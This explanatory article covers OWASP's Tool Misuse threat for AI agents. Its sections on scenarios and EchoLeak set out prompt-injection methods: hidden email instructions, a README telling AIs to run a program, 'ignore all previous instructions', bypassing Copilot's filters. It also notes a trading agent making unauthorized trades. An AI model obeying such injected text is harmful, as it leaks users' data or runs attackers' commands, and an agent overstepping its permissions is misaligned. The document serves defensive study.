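# Tool Misuse (T2) in OWASP's "Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations"

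## The OWASP guide and where tool misuse sits in it

Tool Misuse (T2) is a category of attack in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into doing harm with tools it has permission to use, such as an email account or a company database. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the agent's settings allow every action it takes. The category comes from OWASP's "Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations" (2025), a free guide to attacks on agents and defenses against them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes security guidance for software developers.

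### Agents, tools, memory and prompt injection

An agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps toward a goal and carries them out. For example, a user might ask an assistant to get them to Lisbon by Tuesday evening for a conference. A plain chatbot would reply with advice, but an agent can search the user's email for the invitation, check the dates against the calendar, look up flights and buy a ticket. No programmer sets this sequence in advance; the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so if the first flight is full, it tries another.

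The inbox search, the calendar and the booking service are the assistant's tools. A language model only produces text, so to buy a ticket it has to write a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a booking function with a flight number and a date. Ordinary program code around the model runs the call with the assistant's credentials and returns the result to the model as text. The airline's server receives a valid request from a valid account, and the request doesn't show whose idea the booking was.

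Agents also have memory. Short-term memory holds information from one session, such as the flights the assistant has just compared. Long-term memory persists between sessions, usually in a separate store, and might hold the user's preference for aisle seats.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, which overwrite the developer's standing instructions to the model, from indirect ones, which come in through outside sources. An assistant that reads email is highly vulnerable to indirect injections because anyone can send it an email. Suppose a message about hotel discounts contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the user's passport scan to the attacker's address. When the assistant reads the message, the user's request and the attacker's instruction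 both reach the model as text. OWASP traces this kind of attack to the lack of separation between data and instructions in agents. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it sends the scan using an email tool that is working exactly as its makers intended, which is tool misuse in its simplest form.

### Who wrote the guide, and for whom

The Agentic Security Initiative, OWASP's working group on AI agents, wrote the guide. When OWASP announced the initiative, it planned a first publication for February 2025 and already listed tool use as a concern, because agents that call outside services or run code on their own create weak points where they connect to other systems. OWASP dates the guide 17 February 2025 and describes it as the first in a series.

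John Sotiropoulos, then of the technology firm Kainos, and Ron F. Del Rosario of the software company SAP led work on the guide. The December 2025 edition credits 39 contributors, including both leads. Most of them work in industry, some at companies that sell security for agents. The seven credited reviewers include Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London. The guide is best read as the considered judgment of practitioners. It has no figures on how often the threats occur and does not score their severity.

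OWASP wrote the guide for "builders and defenders" of agent applications, meaning developers, software architects, test engineers and security staff, and planned later guides for managers. The guide covers only agents built on large language models. It leaves out dangers that these agents share with other software and refers readers to older OWASP lists for those. One of those lists, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, contains the older entry closest to T2, called Excessive Agency, which covers systems with too much functionality, permission or autonomy.

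### A threat model without a standard method

A threat model is an organized account of how somebody could attack a system and what its owners should do about it. OWASP borrows four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for threat modeling. The questions are what the team is building, how it could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the response was good enough. For the travel assistant, the answer to the first question is a list of parts (model, inbox, calendar, payment card) and their connections, and the white-on-white email is one answer to the second.

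Security engineers have established methods for this. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, sorts threats under six headings: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. PASTA works through an analysis in stages, from business goals to simulated attacks. OWASP argues that both were designed around traditional software flaws, so analysts must extend them or map them onto AI. The passport example supports this, at least for STRIDE. The leak counts as information disclosure, but that heading describes the damage and gives the analyst little help with the cause, which is that the model treated a sentence in an email as an instruction.

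*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method made for agents, for splitting an agent system into layers and looking for threats in each. Ken Huang, who was also a core contributor to the OWASP guide, published MAESTRO eleven days before the guide's first edition came out. OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but declines to build on it because formal methods can put off newcomers who are only trying to understand the threats, and because MAESTRO also covers ordinary machine-learning and application threats, which the group had decided to leave to other guides. MAESTRO's publication cannot have prompted the decision not to build on it, because OWASP had already committed to modeling threats on "an agreed Agentic Reference Architecture" when it launched the initiative.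 OWASP advises organizations to choose whichever method suits them and to take note of what MAESTRO adds.

A reference architecture is a generic system plan that fits many products and shows where an attack could occur. In OWASP's plan for a single agent, an application contains the agent, which takes in natural language, sometimes with files or images, and uses one or more language models for reasoning. The agent can call services, which may be built-in functions, local programs or remote systems. Supporting stores hold long-term memory and documents that the agent looks up. Either the application's framework issues the tool calls, or the model returns the code for a call and the agent runs it. A system with several agents has much the same structure, but adds messages between agents and, in some designs, a coordinator that assigns work.

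The travel assistant illustrates all of this and shows why T1 and T2 come first on the list. T1 is Memory Poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data in an agent's memory. OWASP identifies memory and tool integration as the two key routes of attack, and considers both more dangerous when nothing constrains the agent's autonomy. The same weakness that lets someone talk an ordinary chatbot into writing something nasty costs money or leaks documents when the agent has a payment card and an inbox.

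### The six questions

The guide has a "decision path" of six yes-or-no questions to help readers find the threats that apply to their system. Each yes leads to a group of threats. The threats are not numbered in the order of the questions, so the table shows the questions and threat numbers side by side.

| Step | Question, in short | Threats to consider after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the agent work out its own steps toward a goal? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation; T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors; T8 Repudiation and Untraceability |
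| 2 | Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions? | T1 Memory Poisoning; T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| 3 | Does it act through tools, system commands or integrations? | **T2 Tool Misuse**; T3 Privilege Compromise; T4 Resource Overload; T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks; T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse; T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
| 4 | Does the system use authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
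| 5 | Does it need people in order to work? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
| 6 | Does it depend on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T13 Rogue Agents; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

The "path" is more like a checklist than a path, since no answer rules out a later question. The travel assistant plans its own steps, remembers preferences, calls tools, logs in to an airline and asks its user to confirm a purchase, so the answer to five of the questions is yes and only the sixth group does not apply. If its makers later add a second agent to handle expense claims, the sixth group will apply too.

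T2 falls under the third question, in the largest of the six groups. The group's other threats concern what an agent does to other systems, or what those systems do to it. In Privilege Compromise (T3), an attacker exploits badly managed permissions to make the agent take unauthorized actions. Resource Overload (T4) covers attempts to exhaust computing power or paid services. T11 covers attacks on agents that write and run code, including remote code execution (RCE), which means getting a machine to run an attacker's program. It is closely related to T2, since OWASP names code generation as one area where tool misuse deserves closer attention. T16 covers abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between an agent and its tools. T17 covers components that were compromised before the agent loaded them,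 such as a tampered library or prompt template.

The groups sort threats by the part of the system that is exposed. This is convenient when working from an architecture diagram, but less so when labeling an incident, which can involve more than one threat. The email with the hidden line changes the assistant's goal, which is T6, and then gets it to send out a document through the email tool, which is T2. OWASP acknowledges this overlap in its T6 entry, which names agent hijacking as a common approach and refers the reader back to Tool Misuse for it. In agent hijacking, an agent takes in manipulated data and then carries out actions its user did not intend.

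### From fifteen threats to seventeen

The first edition, version 1.0, had fifteen threats. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling* (Torkura, 2025), a slide deck from April of that year, gives the range as T1 to T15 and reproduces the descriptions of the first four. Its definition of T2 matches the one in the summary table of version 1.1 word for word. The guide also contains a longer definition. *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* (Farry, 2025), a September article on the technology news site InfoQ, quotes that definition in its current form. Both definitions therefore predate version 1.1, the December revision that OWASP now distributes.

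Version 1.1 came out on 9 December 2025, together with a separate list of the ten most pressing risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, called version 1.1 a "minor update" to bring the guide into line with the new list. It also added T16 and T17, which matters to anyone who refers to threats by number.

The revision also left a contradiction in the text. The chapter that introduces the threats says that "tools" includes the supply chain, and that "we have not introduced a new threat or vulnerability" for it because the older list for language-model applications covers the subject. But the table a few pages later includes T17, Supply Chain Compromise. The earlier passage is almost certainly left over from before T17 was added. This matters a little for T2, because a reader who stops at that passage could classify a poisoned tool as tool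 misuse, when version 1.1 covers it under T17.

OWASP's contributors have not always made this distinction the same way. In 2025 an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it to developers. Version 1.1 lists the case as its first supply chain attack scenario. In the announcement published the same day, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give Amazon Q as their example of tool misuse. Both labels are defensible, because the prompt arrived through the supply chain and, if it had worked as the attacker hoped, would have done its damage through the agent's legitimate tools.

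Loose numbering causes practical problems because other people build on the list. OWASP's April follow-up, the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), applies what it calls "our master agentic threat taxonomy" to systems of several agents. By July, three commercial testing products checked agents against the threats in the guide (OWASP, 2025). MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, an independent playbook, keeps the original fifteen threats and adds its own, numbered T16 to T47. It includes a warning that these additions are not OWASP's, but OWASP has since given T16 and T17 its own meanings. A security report that cites "T16" therefore needs to name its source. T2 has kept its number and subject in all of these documents.

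## What counts as tool misuse under the definition

Version 1.1 of OWASP's guide defines Tool Misuse twice, briefly in the threat table and at more length in the "taxonomy navigator", the chapter built around the six questions. In both definitions, attackers manipulate an agent into abusing its tools while the agent stays within its permissions ("operating within authorized permissions" in one, "staying within granted permissions" in the other).

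In the table, the attacker uses "deceptive prompts or commands". The navigator replaces the commands with "operational misdirection", which OWASP doesn't explain. The phrase probably means misleading the agent about its situation, for example with a false search result that makes a harmful action look like the sensible next step. The navigator also lists outcomes, which the table doesn't: "unauthorized data access, system manipulation, or resource exploitation". Only the table mentions agent hijacking.

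### Five conditions

Together, the two wordings give five conditions for tool misuse. The table below has one case that meets all five, in which the travel assistant reads a hidden instruction in an email and sends the user's passport scan to a stranger. The first four failing cases come from OWASP's entries for other threats, whose numbers are in brackets.

| Condition | How the passport case meets it | A case that fails it |
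|---|---|---|
| There is an attacker | A stranger wrote the email | A stock-trading agent puts its profit target first and makes unauthorized trades, with nobody manipulating it (T7) |
| The attacker deceives the agent | The assistant treats the hidden line as a request | A thief finds an agent's access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it directly (T9) |
| The agent does the harm with tools it is allowed to use | The assistant uses its own email tool | A manipulated assistant shows the user a false bank account number, and the user makes the payment (T15) |
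| The agent stays within its granted permissions | Its account may send any file to any address | An attacker gets an agent to take on temporary administrator rights, then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them (T3) |
| Harm results | The stranger has the passport scan | The model ignores the hidden line and sends nothing |

The attacker can be the agent's own user, such as a customer who talks a shop's support agent into emailing out other people's order histories.

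Deception is the loosest of the five. OWASP's examples of attacks include an order to ignore all previous instructions, followed by a demand that a chatbot chain its tools and send unauthorized emails. The order is open about its purpose, so it isn't deceptive in the ordinary sense. It makes more sense to read "deceptive" as covering any input that gets an agent to obey somebody with no right to give the order.

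The two wordings differ on whether misuse requires harm. Under the table's wording, a hijacked agent need only carry out "unintended actions", which might or might not lead to malicious use of a tool. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant send a stranger the word "hello", that counts under the table's wording but hardly fits the navigator's list of outcomes. A developer should fix the weakness either way, because an attacker can ask for the passport in the next email. But people counting incidents will get different totals depending on which definition they use.

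### Permitted and unauthorized at the same time

The navigator's definition appears to contradict itself. If the agent never exceeds its permissions, how can its access to data be unauthorized?

"Authorized" has two senses. An act is authorized in the technical sense if the agent's credentials allow it, and in the everyday sense if the person entitled to decide wanted it. Sending the passport scan to a stranger is authorized only in the technical sense. The mail server allows the assistant's account to send messages, but the user connected the assistant to email so that it could arrange travel, and never wanted a stranger to have the scan. Similarly, an accountant who pays a forged invoice has the authority to make payments, and the bank processes this one correctly, but the company never owed the money.

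The assistant can have permission to do something the user doesn't want because permissions are much coarser than wishes. The user wants the assistant to send an itinerary to the conference organizer, but not to send identity documents to strangers. A typical email permission can't make this distinction because it only determines whether the account can send email at all. OWASP warns that overly broad permissions let attackers turn an agent from retrieving information to leaking it. Narrower permissions help, but they can't remove the problem when the job involves writing to people who couldn't be listed in advance.

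This is also why tool misuse is hard to detect. Ordinary access controls check only whether the agent is technically permitted to make a call, and neither they nor the mail log record what the user wanted. Chaining makes detection harder still, because the harm may lie in the combination of calls rather than in any single call. Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as "in policy" and gives the example of a company's agent with a tool that accepts plain-language commands, such as one to clean out old items and summarize the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data out of the company.

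The tool is meant to delete old records, and emailing a summary is routine. To recognize the attack, a monitor would need evidence that the records were not old and that the recipient had no legitimate reason to receive them. OWASP also describes a chain with no outgoing email, in which the agent fetches sensitive data through one tool and includes it in a reply that the user can see. The data can leak this way even if each tool correctly enforces its own restrictions.

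OWASP contrasts this with "traditional exploits". The contrast holds for malware and stolen passwords but is weaker for fraud against people, which has always worked by getting someone with real authority to misuse it. The guide has no measurements of how often monitors miss tool misuse, so the claim about detection rests on the reasoning above.

### Agent hijacking and the NIST test

For agent hijacking, OWASP refers readers to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that appeared in January 2025, a month before the guide. CAISI defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, "causing it to take unintended, harmful actions". Like OWASP, CAISI traces the attack to the lack of separation between instructions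 and data, which it considers an old problem in computer security.

OWASP's definition is broader. It requires manipulated data but not instructions, so a false price list could hijack an agent under OWASP's definition but not under CAISI's. OWASP also leaves out the word "harmful". In a 2026 follow-up, CAISI uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. Under any of these definitions, hijacking covers only part of T2, because an attacker can also type a malicious request directly into the agent.

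The blog mainly covers CAISI's test of how easily attackers could hijack an agent. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each trial, the agent received a legitimate task and came across data containing an attack while working on it. The hijack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

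The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, using some of the workspace tasks and holding out others for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is now two years old, so these rates are not estimates for current agents. But a low success rate for known attacks is still little evidence of how a model would fare against attacks designed for it.

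CAISI also examined five of the attacker's tasks separately. In one, the agent only had to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. In another, it had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%. Because a model's behavior varies between attempts, the rate rose to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, which is easy for an attacker who can send emails for free.

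The agent attempted all of this with tools that the test environment had given it, so the hijacks fit T2's condition about permissions. Some fit the condition about harm better than others. AgentDojo counts both the innocuous email and the ransom demand as full successes, so an average over the two hides the difference in harm. CAISI therefore suggests looking at the success rate for each task as well as the average.

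### Excessive Agency describes the design

OWASP's older entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, concerns the design of systems with too much functionality, permission or autonomy. It defines a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". An attacker, an innocent but badly written prompt, or a poor model can trigger the damage.

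The entry's main example is an assistant that only has to summarize incoming mail. Its developer chose a plugin that can also send mail, and a malicious message tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plugin that can only read mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or having the user review every draft and press "send".

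This incident is also tool misuse. The unnecessary sending function is Excessive Agency, and the attack that exploited it is T2. Either can occur without the other. A document reader with a delete function that nobody needs has excessive agency even if no attacker ever finds that function. The travel assistant, by contrast, needs to send email to do its job. Its makers could reduce its autonomy by having the user confirm each message, but there is no surplus function to remove, and an attacker can still try to misuse the email function.

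OWASP gives a different reason for saying that the older entry, Excessive Agency, covers T2 only "partially". It argues that agents connect to tools more dynamically than earlier applications did, rely on them more and have more autonomy. An ordinary language-model application uses tools within one session, whereas an agent keeps memories and can pass work to other agents, so a manipulation can take effect later or elsewhere. This argument is only half convincing, because the Excessive Agency entry already covers agents that choose their own tools and call a model repeatedly, and it lists a compromised fellow agent as a trigger. It doesn't cover long-term memory, but the difference between a weakness and an attack is a better reason for having two entries.

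Excessive Agency was LLM06 in the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) released a new edition on 3 August 2026, and in OWASP's September announcement Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls Excessive Agency "now number three". He also considers it the risk on which expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. The security company Akamai cites the entry as LLM03. In the 2025 list, LLM03 was Supply Chain, which the guide's T2 entry also mentions as a related risk. A reference to "LLM03" is therefore ambiguous without the year.

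### Wider definitions in ASI02 and AIVSS

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released alongside version 1.1, has its own entry for tool misuse, ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation). Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, summarizes it as agents misusing legitimate tools through "prompt manipulation or privilege control". T2 describes attackers manipulating agents, whereas ASI02 describes agents misusing tools, which leaves room for cases without an attacker.

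Other summaries of ASI02 include causes besides deception. *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, lists ambiguous instructions, unsafe delegation and flawed planning alongside prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts, excess privilege and poisoned inputs. Suppose a user tells the travel assistant to clear out old trips, and it cancels next month's flight because the user booked it a year ago. This fits ASI02 as Snyk describes it, but it isn't T2 because nobody deceived the assistant. Snyk keeps two of T2's conditions, a legitimate tool and an agent that stays within its permissions.

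Sotiropoulos still explains ASI02 mainly in terms of attackers who influence which tool the agent chooses or what inputs it supplies. The change therefore affects the definition's scope more than its emphasis. Others in the industry define the field in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) includes both attacks and accidental harm from misaligned agents under agent security.

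According to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's guide to the entry, ASI02 also corresponds to two numbered threats besides T2. They are Resource Overload (T4), for agents that get stuck in loops and run up charges for outside services, and Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16), for attacks that poison a tool's definition. A security team can normally file a T2 finding under ASI02, but an ASI02 finding may be a different threat.

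The broadest definition is in version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring the severity of agent vulnerabilities. It defines tool misuse as any interaction between an agent and its tools or other outside resources that has "aberrant or detrimental operational outcomes". This keeps only two of T2's five conditions, harm and the involvement of tools, and the tools needn't be legitimate. The causes include tampered tool descriptions, but also confusing tool names, outdated login methods, and deficiencies in the agent's reasoning or alignment. The entry also includes missing logs and missing emergency shutdown controls, which are absent defenses rather than misuse. T2 appears as one item in the entry, "Compromised Tool Usage", in which an attacker manipulates an agent into using a benign tool harmfully.

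The breadth has a reason. OWASP says that the ASI categories emphasize attackers' techniques and ways of failing, while AIVSS needs classes of vulnerability that a team can score. The score starts from CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale for software flaws, and adds an uplift for the agent:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The ten agent factors include autonomy, tool access and memory across sessions, and each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier reflects how mature the known exploits are. For example, a flaw with a base score of 6, factors adding up to 5 and the default multiplier of 0.97 gets an uplift of 1.94, for a total of 7.9. Strong defenses multiply that total by 0.67, reducing it to 5.3.

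OWASP describes the AIVSS list as being in descending order of severity, as experts judged it, and puts tool misuse first. But in the document's own December 2025 survey, contributors ranked access control violations highest and put tool misuse in the upper middle, as something that magnifies the damage once another control has failed.

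## The attack scenarios and the recommended defenses

Version 1.1 of the guide describes six attack scenarios for Tool Misuse in one sentence each. OWASP names the attacker's method and the damage but mostly leaves out the steps in between.

| Scenario | What the attacker influences | Tool that acts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter pollution | The inputs to a booking system's function call | The booking function | The system reserves 500 seats instead of one |
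| Tool chain manipulation | The sequence of a customer service agent's actions | Customer records, then automated email | The attacker receives high-value customer records |
| Automated tool abuse | What a document processing system produces | Document creation and distribution | A large phishing campaign |
| Memory poisoning | The agent's long-term memory | Not specified | Unauthorized actions in later sessions |
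| Vector database | Stored text that the agent looks up | Not specified | Unsafe or unauthorized decisions |
| Prompt injection | The agent's goal | A shell, which runs system commands | A malicious command runs |

A parameter is an input that the model fills in when it calls a tool. OWASP doesn't explain how the attacker changes one seat to 500, but a simple method could work. A customer's message could include "group reference 500", and the model could copy that number into the field for seats. If the function accepts any whole number, the order would go through. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists parameter smuggling and ambiguous input types among the weaknesses of tool interfaces.

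The survey also describes the shell scenario in more detail. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's introductory file, telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file, adds the instruction to its plan and passes the command to the shell.

A vector database stores text as lists of numbers so that an agent can find passages close in meaning to a question. An attacker who can add a document to the database can influence what the agent reads weeks later. This scenario and the one about memory also fit Memory Poisoning (T1).

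The first three of the six scenarios mainly describe damage, and the other three describe ways of reaching the agent, so one attack can involve both. For example, a hidden instruction could cause the 500-seat booking, and a false memory could start the phishing campaign. A test team would learn more by combining the scenarios than by trying each one separately.

Version 1.1 has no list of changes, so it is unclear which scenarios were already in version 1.0. OWASP may have added the last three at a different time, since their titles all begin "Tool Misuse or Agent Hijacking", unlike those of the first three, but this is weak evidence.

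### Three example systems

The guide ends with threat models for example systems. OWASP's introduction announces four, but there are only three, all with an entry for T2.

The first system is a workplace assistant that can read its user's email, files and calendar. An indirect prompt injection makes it search them for sensitive information and send what it finds to the attacker in a calendar invite. A company that scans outgoing email for confidential material could easily miss this if nobody thought to scan calendar invites too.

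In a smart home, an agent manages the security cameras. An attacker tricks it into clearing the intrusion logs, which hides a break-in. No data leaves the house, so a defense that only detects data leaks would miss the attack.

The last example is an agent that processes employees' expense claims. An attacker submits a malformed invoice that still passes as valid and causes the agent to export customer records and email them to the attacker's domain. OWASP explains that the agent makes no further check because the email tool is a trusted function. But an agent that reimburses staff has no apparent need to export customer records, and removing that access would stop the attack without any monitoring. The workplace and travel assistants have no unneeded access of this kind to remove.

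### How close EchoLeak comes to the calendar example

The workplace example resembles EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security made public in June 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim built a working demonstration in January and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May.

The attack starts with an email to an employee. The attacker words it as an ordinary request to a person, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image link. The link's address contains confidential details from the documents. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker.

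Microsoft had two more safeguards. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's software loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it.

EchoLeak closely matches OWASP's calendar example until the data leaves. In both, a stranger's text reaches an assistant that has permission to read confidential material, and the assistant collects that material for the attacker. The calendar attack then needs a call to the calendar tool, whereas Copilot, which couldn't send email on its own, only had to write an answer. Requiring approval for outgoing invites would therefore stop the calendar attack but not EchoLeak.

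The guide has a closer match for EchoLeak under Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6), where an assistant shows the user a link containing sensitive data and the data leaks when the user clicks it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues likewise use EchoLeak as their example of goal hijacking, not tool misuse. EchoLeak could still count as T2, because OWASP accepts that the sources an agent searches can be tools. On that reading, Copilot misused its search tool, even though no tool sent the data out.

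Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events, therefore records it as a demonstration rather than realized harm. It also notes that Copilot retrieved the data during a session the user had started. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything malicious, but the victim did have to use Copilot.

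### What OWASP recommends

OWASP gives a short list of defenses in the T2 table entry and a longer one in Playbook 3, which also covers the five other threats in T2's group. Several of the measures restrict a tool call before it runs:

- Access policies limit which tools an agent can call, and function-level authentication requires a check before it can use one.
- Just-in-time access grants a tool only when a task requires it and withdraws it immediately afterwards.
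- Pre-execution validation means checking a proposed call before it takes effect.
- Rate limits restrict how often an agent can call a service in a given period.
- Risk scoring restricts tools when something looks wrong, such as unusual behavior by the user.

Just-in-time access would help with the expense agent, which doesn't need an export tool while it reads an invoice. It wouldn't help with the 500-seat booking, because the agent needs the booking tool when the attack happens.

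Sandboxes limit the damage a tool can do once it runs. OWASP recommends isolated environments with no access to sensitive resources or the wider network, limits on processor time and memory, and a reset after every use. In the shell scenario, the malicious command would have access to little worth stealing and no network connection to send it over. A sandbox would do little to limit the harm from the 500-seat booking, because the seats are held in an outside reservation system.

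OWASP recommends requiring explicit user approval for financial, medical and administrative functions, and having a person check AI-generated code before it runs with elevated privileges. OWASP lists both measures as "reactive", although they come before the action, so the playbook's division into proactive, reactive and detective steps does not reliably indicate when a defense takes effect.

OWASP's remaining recommendations are to log every tool call, send alerts when an agent calls the same tool many times in quick succession, and detect "command chaining that circumvents security policies". It doesn't explain how to recognize such a chain, which is the hard part. The smart-home example shows that the log must be stored where the agent can't delete it. OWASP recommends tamper-proof audit trails in Playbook 1, on manipulated reasoning, but not in Playbook 3.

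### Which check stops which attack

Suppose seats cost $200 each and a customer wants one. A manipulated input makes the agent order 500, which raises the total to $100,000. The access check allows the order because the agent has permission to book. A rate limit of ten calls an hour doesn't stop it either, because the agent makes only one call.

A cap of nine seats per call would stop the order. OWASP doesn't mention caps on quantity, but they are a simple form of pre-execution validation. An approval step would also work, as long as the customer sees the quantity and the price. A customer who sees only "Confirm your booking to Lisbon?" will probably say yes.

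An attacker who can keep manipulating the agent can get around the cap by splitting the order into 56 calls, 55 for nine seats and one for five. Even with the rate limit, the agent can make ten of those calls in the first hour, for a total of 90 seats and $18,000. A daily limit on the total number of seats per customer prevents this workaround, but it also means that a school party of 30 needs a member of staff to make its booking.

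A rate limit works much better against mass mailing. If the document system tries to send 5,000 phishing messages one at a time and the limit is 50 an hour, only 50 people receive one in the first hour, and the burst can alert the security team. But many email tools accept a list of recipients, so a single call with 5,000 addresses would pass. The limit therefore needs to count recipients as well as calls.

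Neither kind of limit catches a short chain of permitted calls. Suppose the customer service agent looks up one customer's record and emails it to someone else. The agent has permission for both calls, the quantities are normal, and two calls are well below the rate limit. A check can detect the problem only by comparing the two calls.

Several recent systems make this kind of comparison. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on individual calls from checks that use the agent's history. Of the systems that use history, SEAgent looks for patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass from one call to another. For the customer service agent, a suitable rule would let data from a customer's record go only to the address in that record. Someone has to think of this rule first, and it would block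 a customer's request to send the data to a new address.

### Tests of similar defenses

OWASP reports no tests of its recommendations, but researchers have tested similar defenses. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a gate that allows or blocks each tool call according to fixed rules. A language model extracts the rules from a written policy in advance, and a separate program repairs or rejects those that can't work. For example, one extracted rule required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, which blocked the lookup tools the agent needed for authentication. While the agent is running, the gate uses no language model and relies on tool results and the user's messages, not the agent's claims.

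The main security test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, which CAISI also used for its hijacking tests. Yu and colleagues combined 16 legitimate tasks with nine attacker goals and ran each pair twice, for 288 attempts. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers compared the gate with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes new rules for each request.

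| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Most of the difference in security comes from one rule in the gate, which lets the agent pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred when the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Progent derived its rules from the request, so they did not restrict the recipient and allowed the attacker's account number. The gate blocked those payments, but it also blocked a legitimate one because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

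In eight of the 288 attempts, the agent redirected the attacker's payment to somebody the user had paid before. The policy permits this, and AgentDojo doesn't count it as a success for the attacker, who received nothing, but the user still made a payment that only the attacker had asked for. In AgentDojo's other three settings, up to 3.6% of attacks succeeded. One successful attack added a calendar entry because the extracted rule was weaker than the written policy.

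The evidence on security is stronger than the evidence on usefulness. With only 16 tasks, the gate's loss of 8.3 percentage points on attack-free runs and its lead over Progent on those runs could both be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also had their small model write Progent's rules. In their own tests, Progent's developers report a loss of only three points, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding.

Narrower permissions can block far more legitimate work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on five small Qwen models that were allowed to read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The read-only setting probably caused most of this loss, because success didn't change on the telecom tasks,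 which didn't require the agent to change any data.

Sankar and colleagues also ran customer service tasks in which the agent could make changes if the customer confirmed them. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With it, they made none. When the gate returned its reason for blocking a call, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the gate, but the difference was not significant. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once, so confirming one seat doesn't authorize 500.

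The best figures on logging and detection come from the transport company Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, so that a detector can compare them. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts a website, the system can detect the mismatch even if the agent had permission for both actions. A quick check screens every event, and a slower one investigates anything suspicious.

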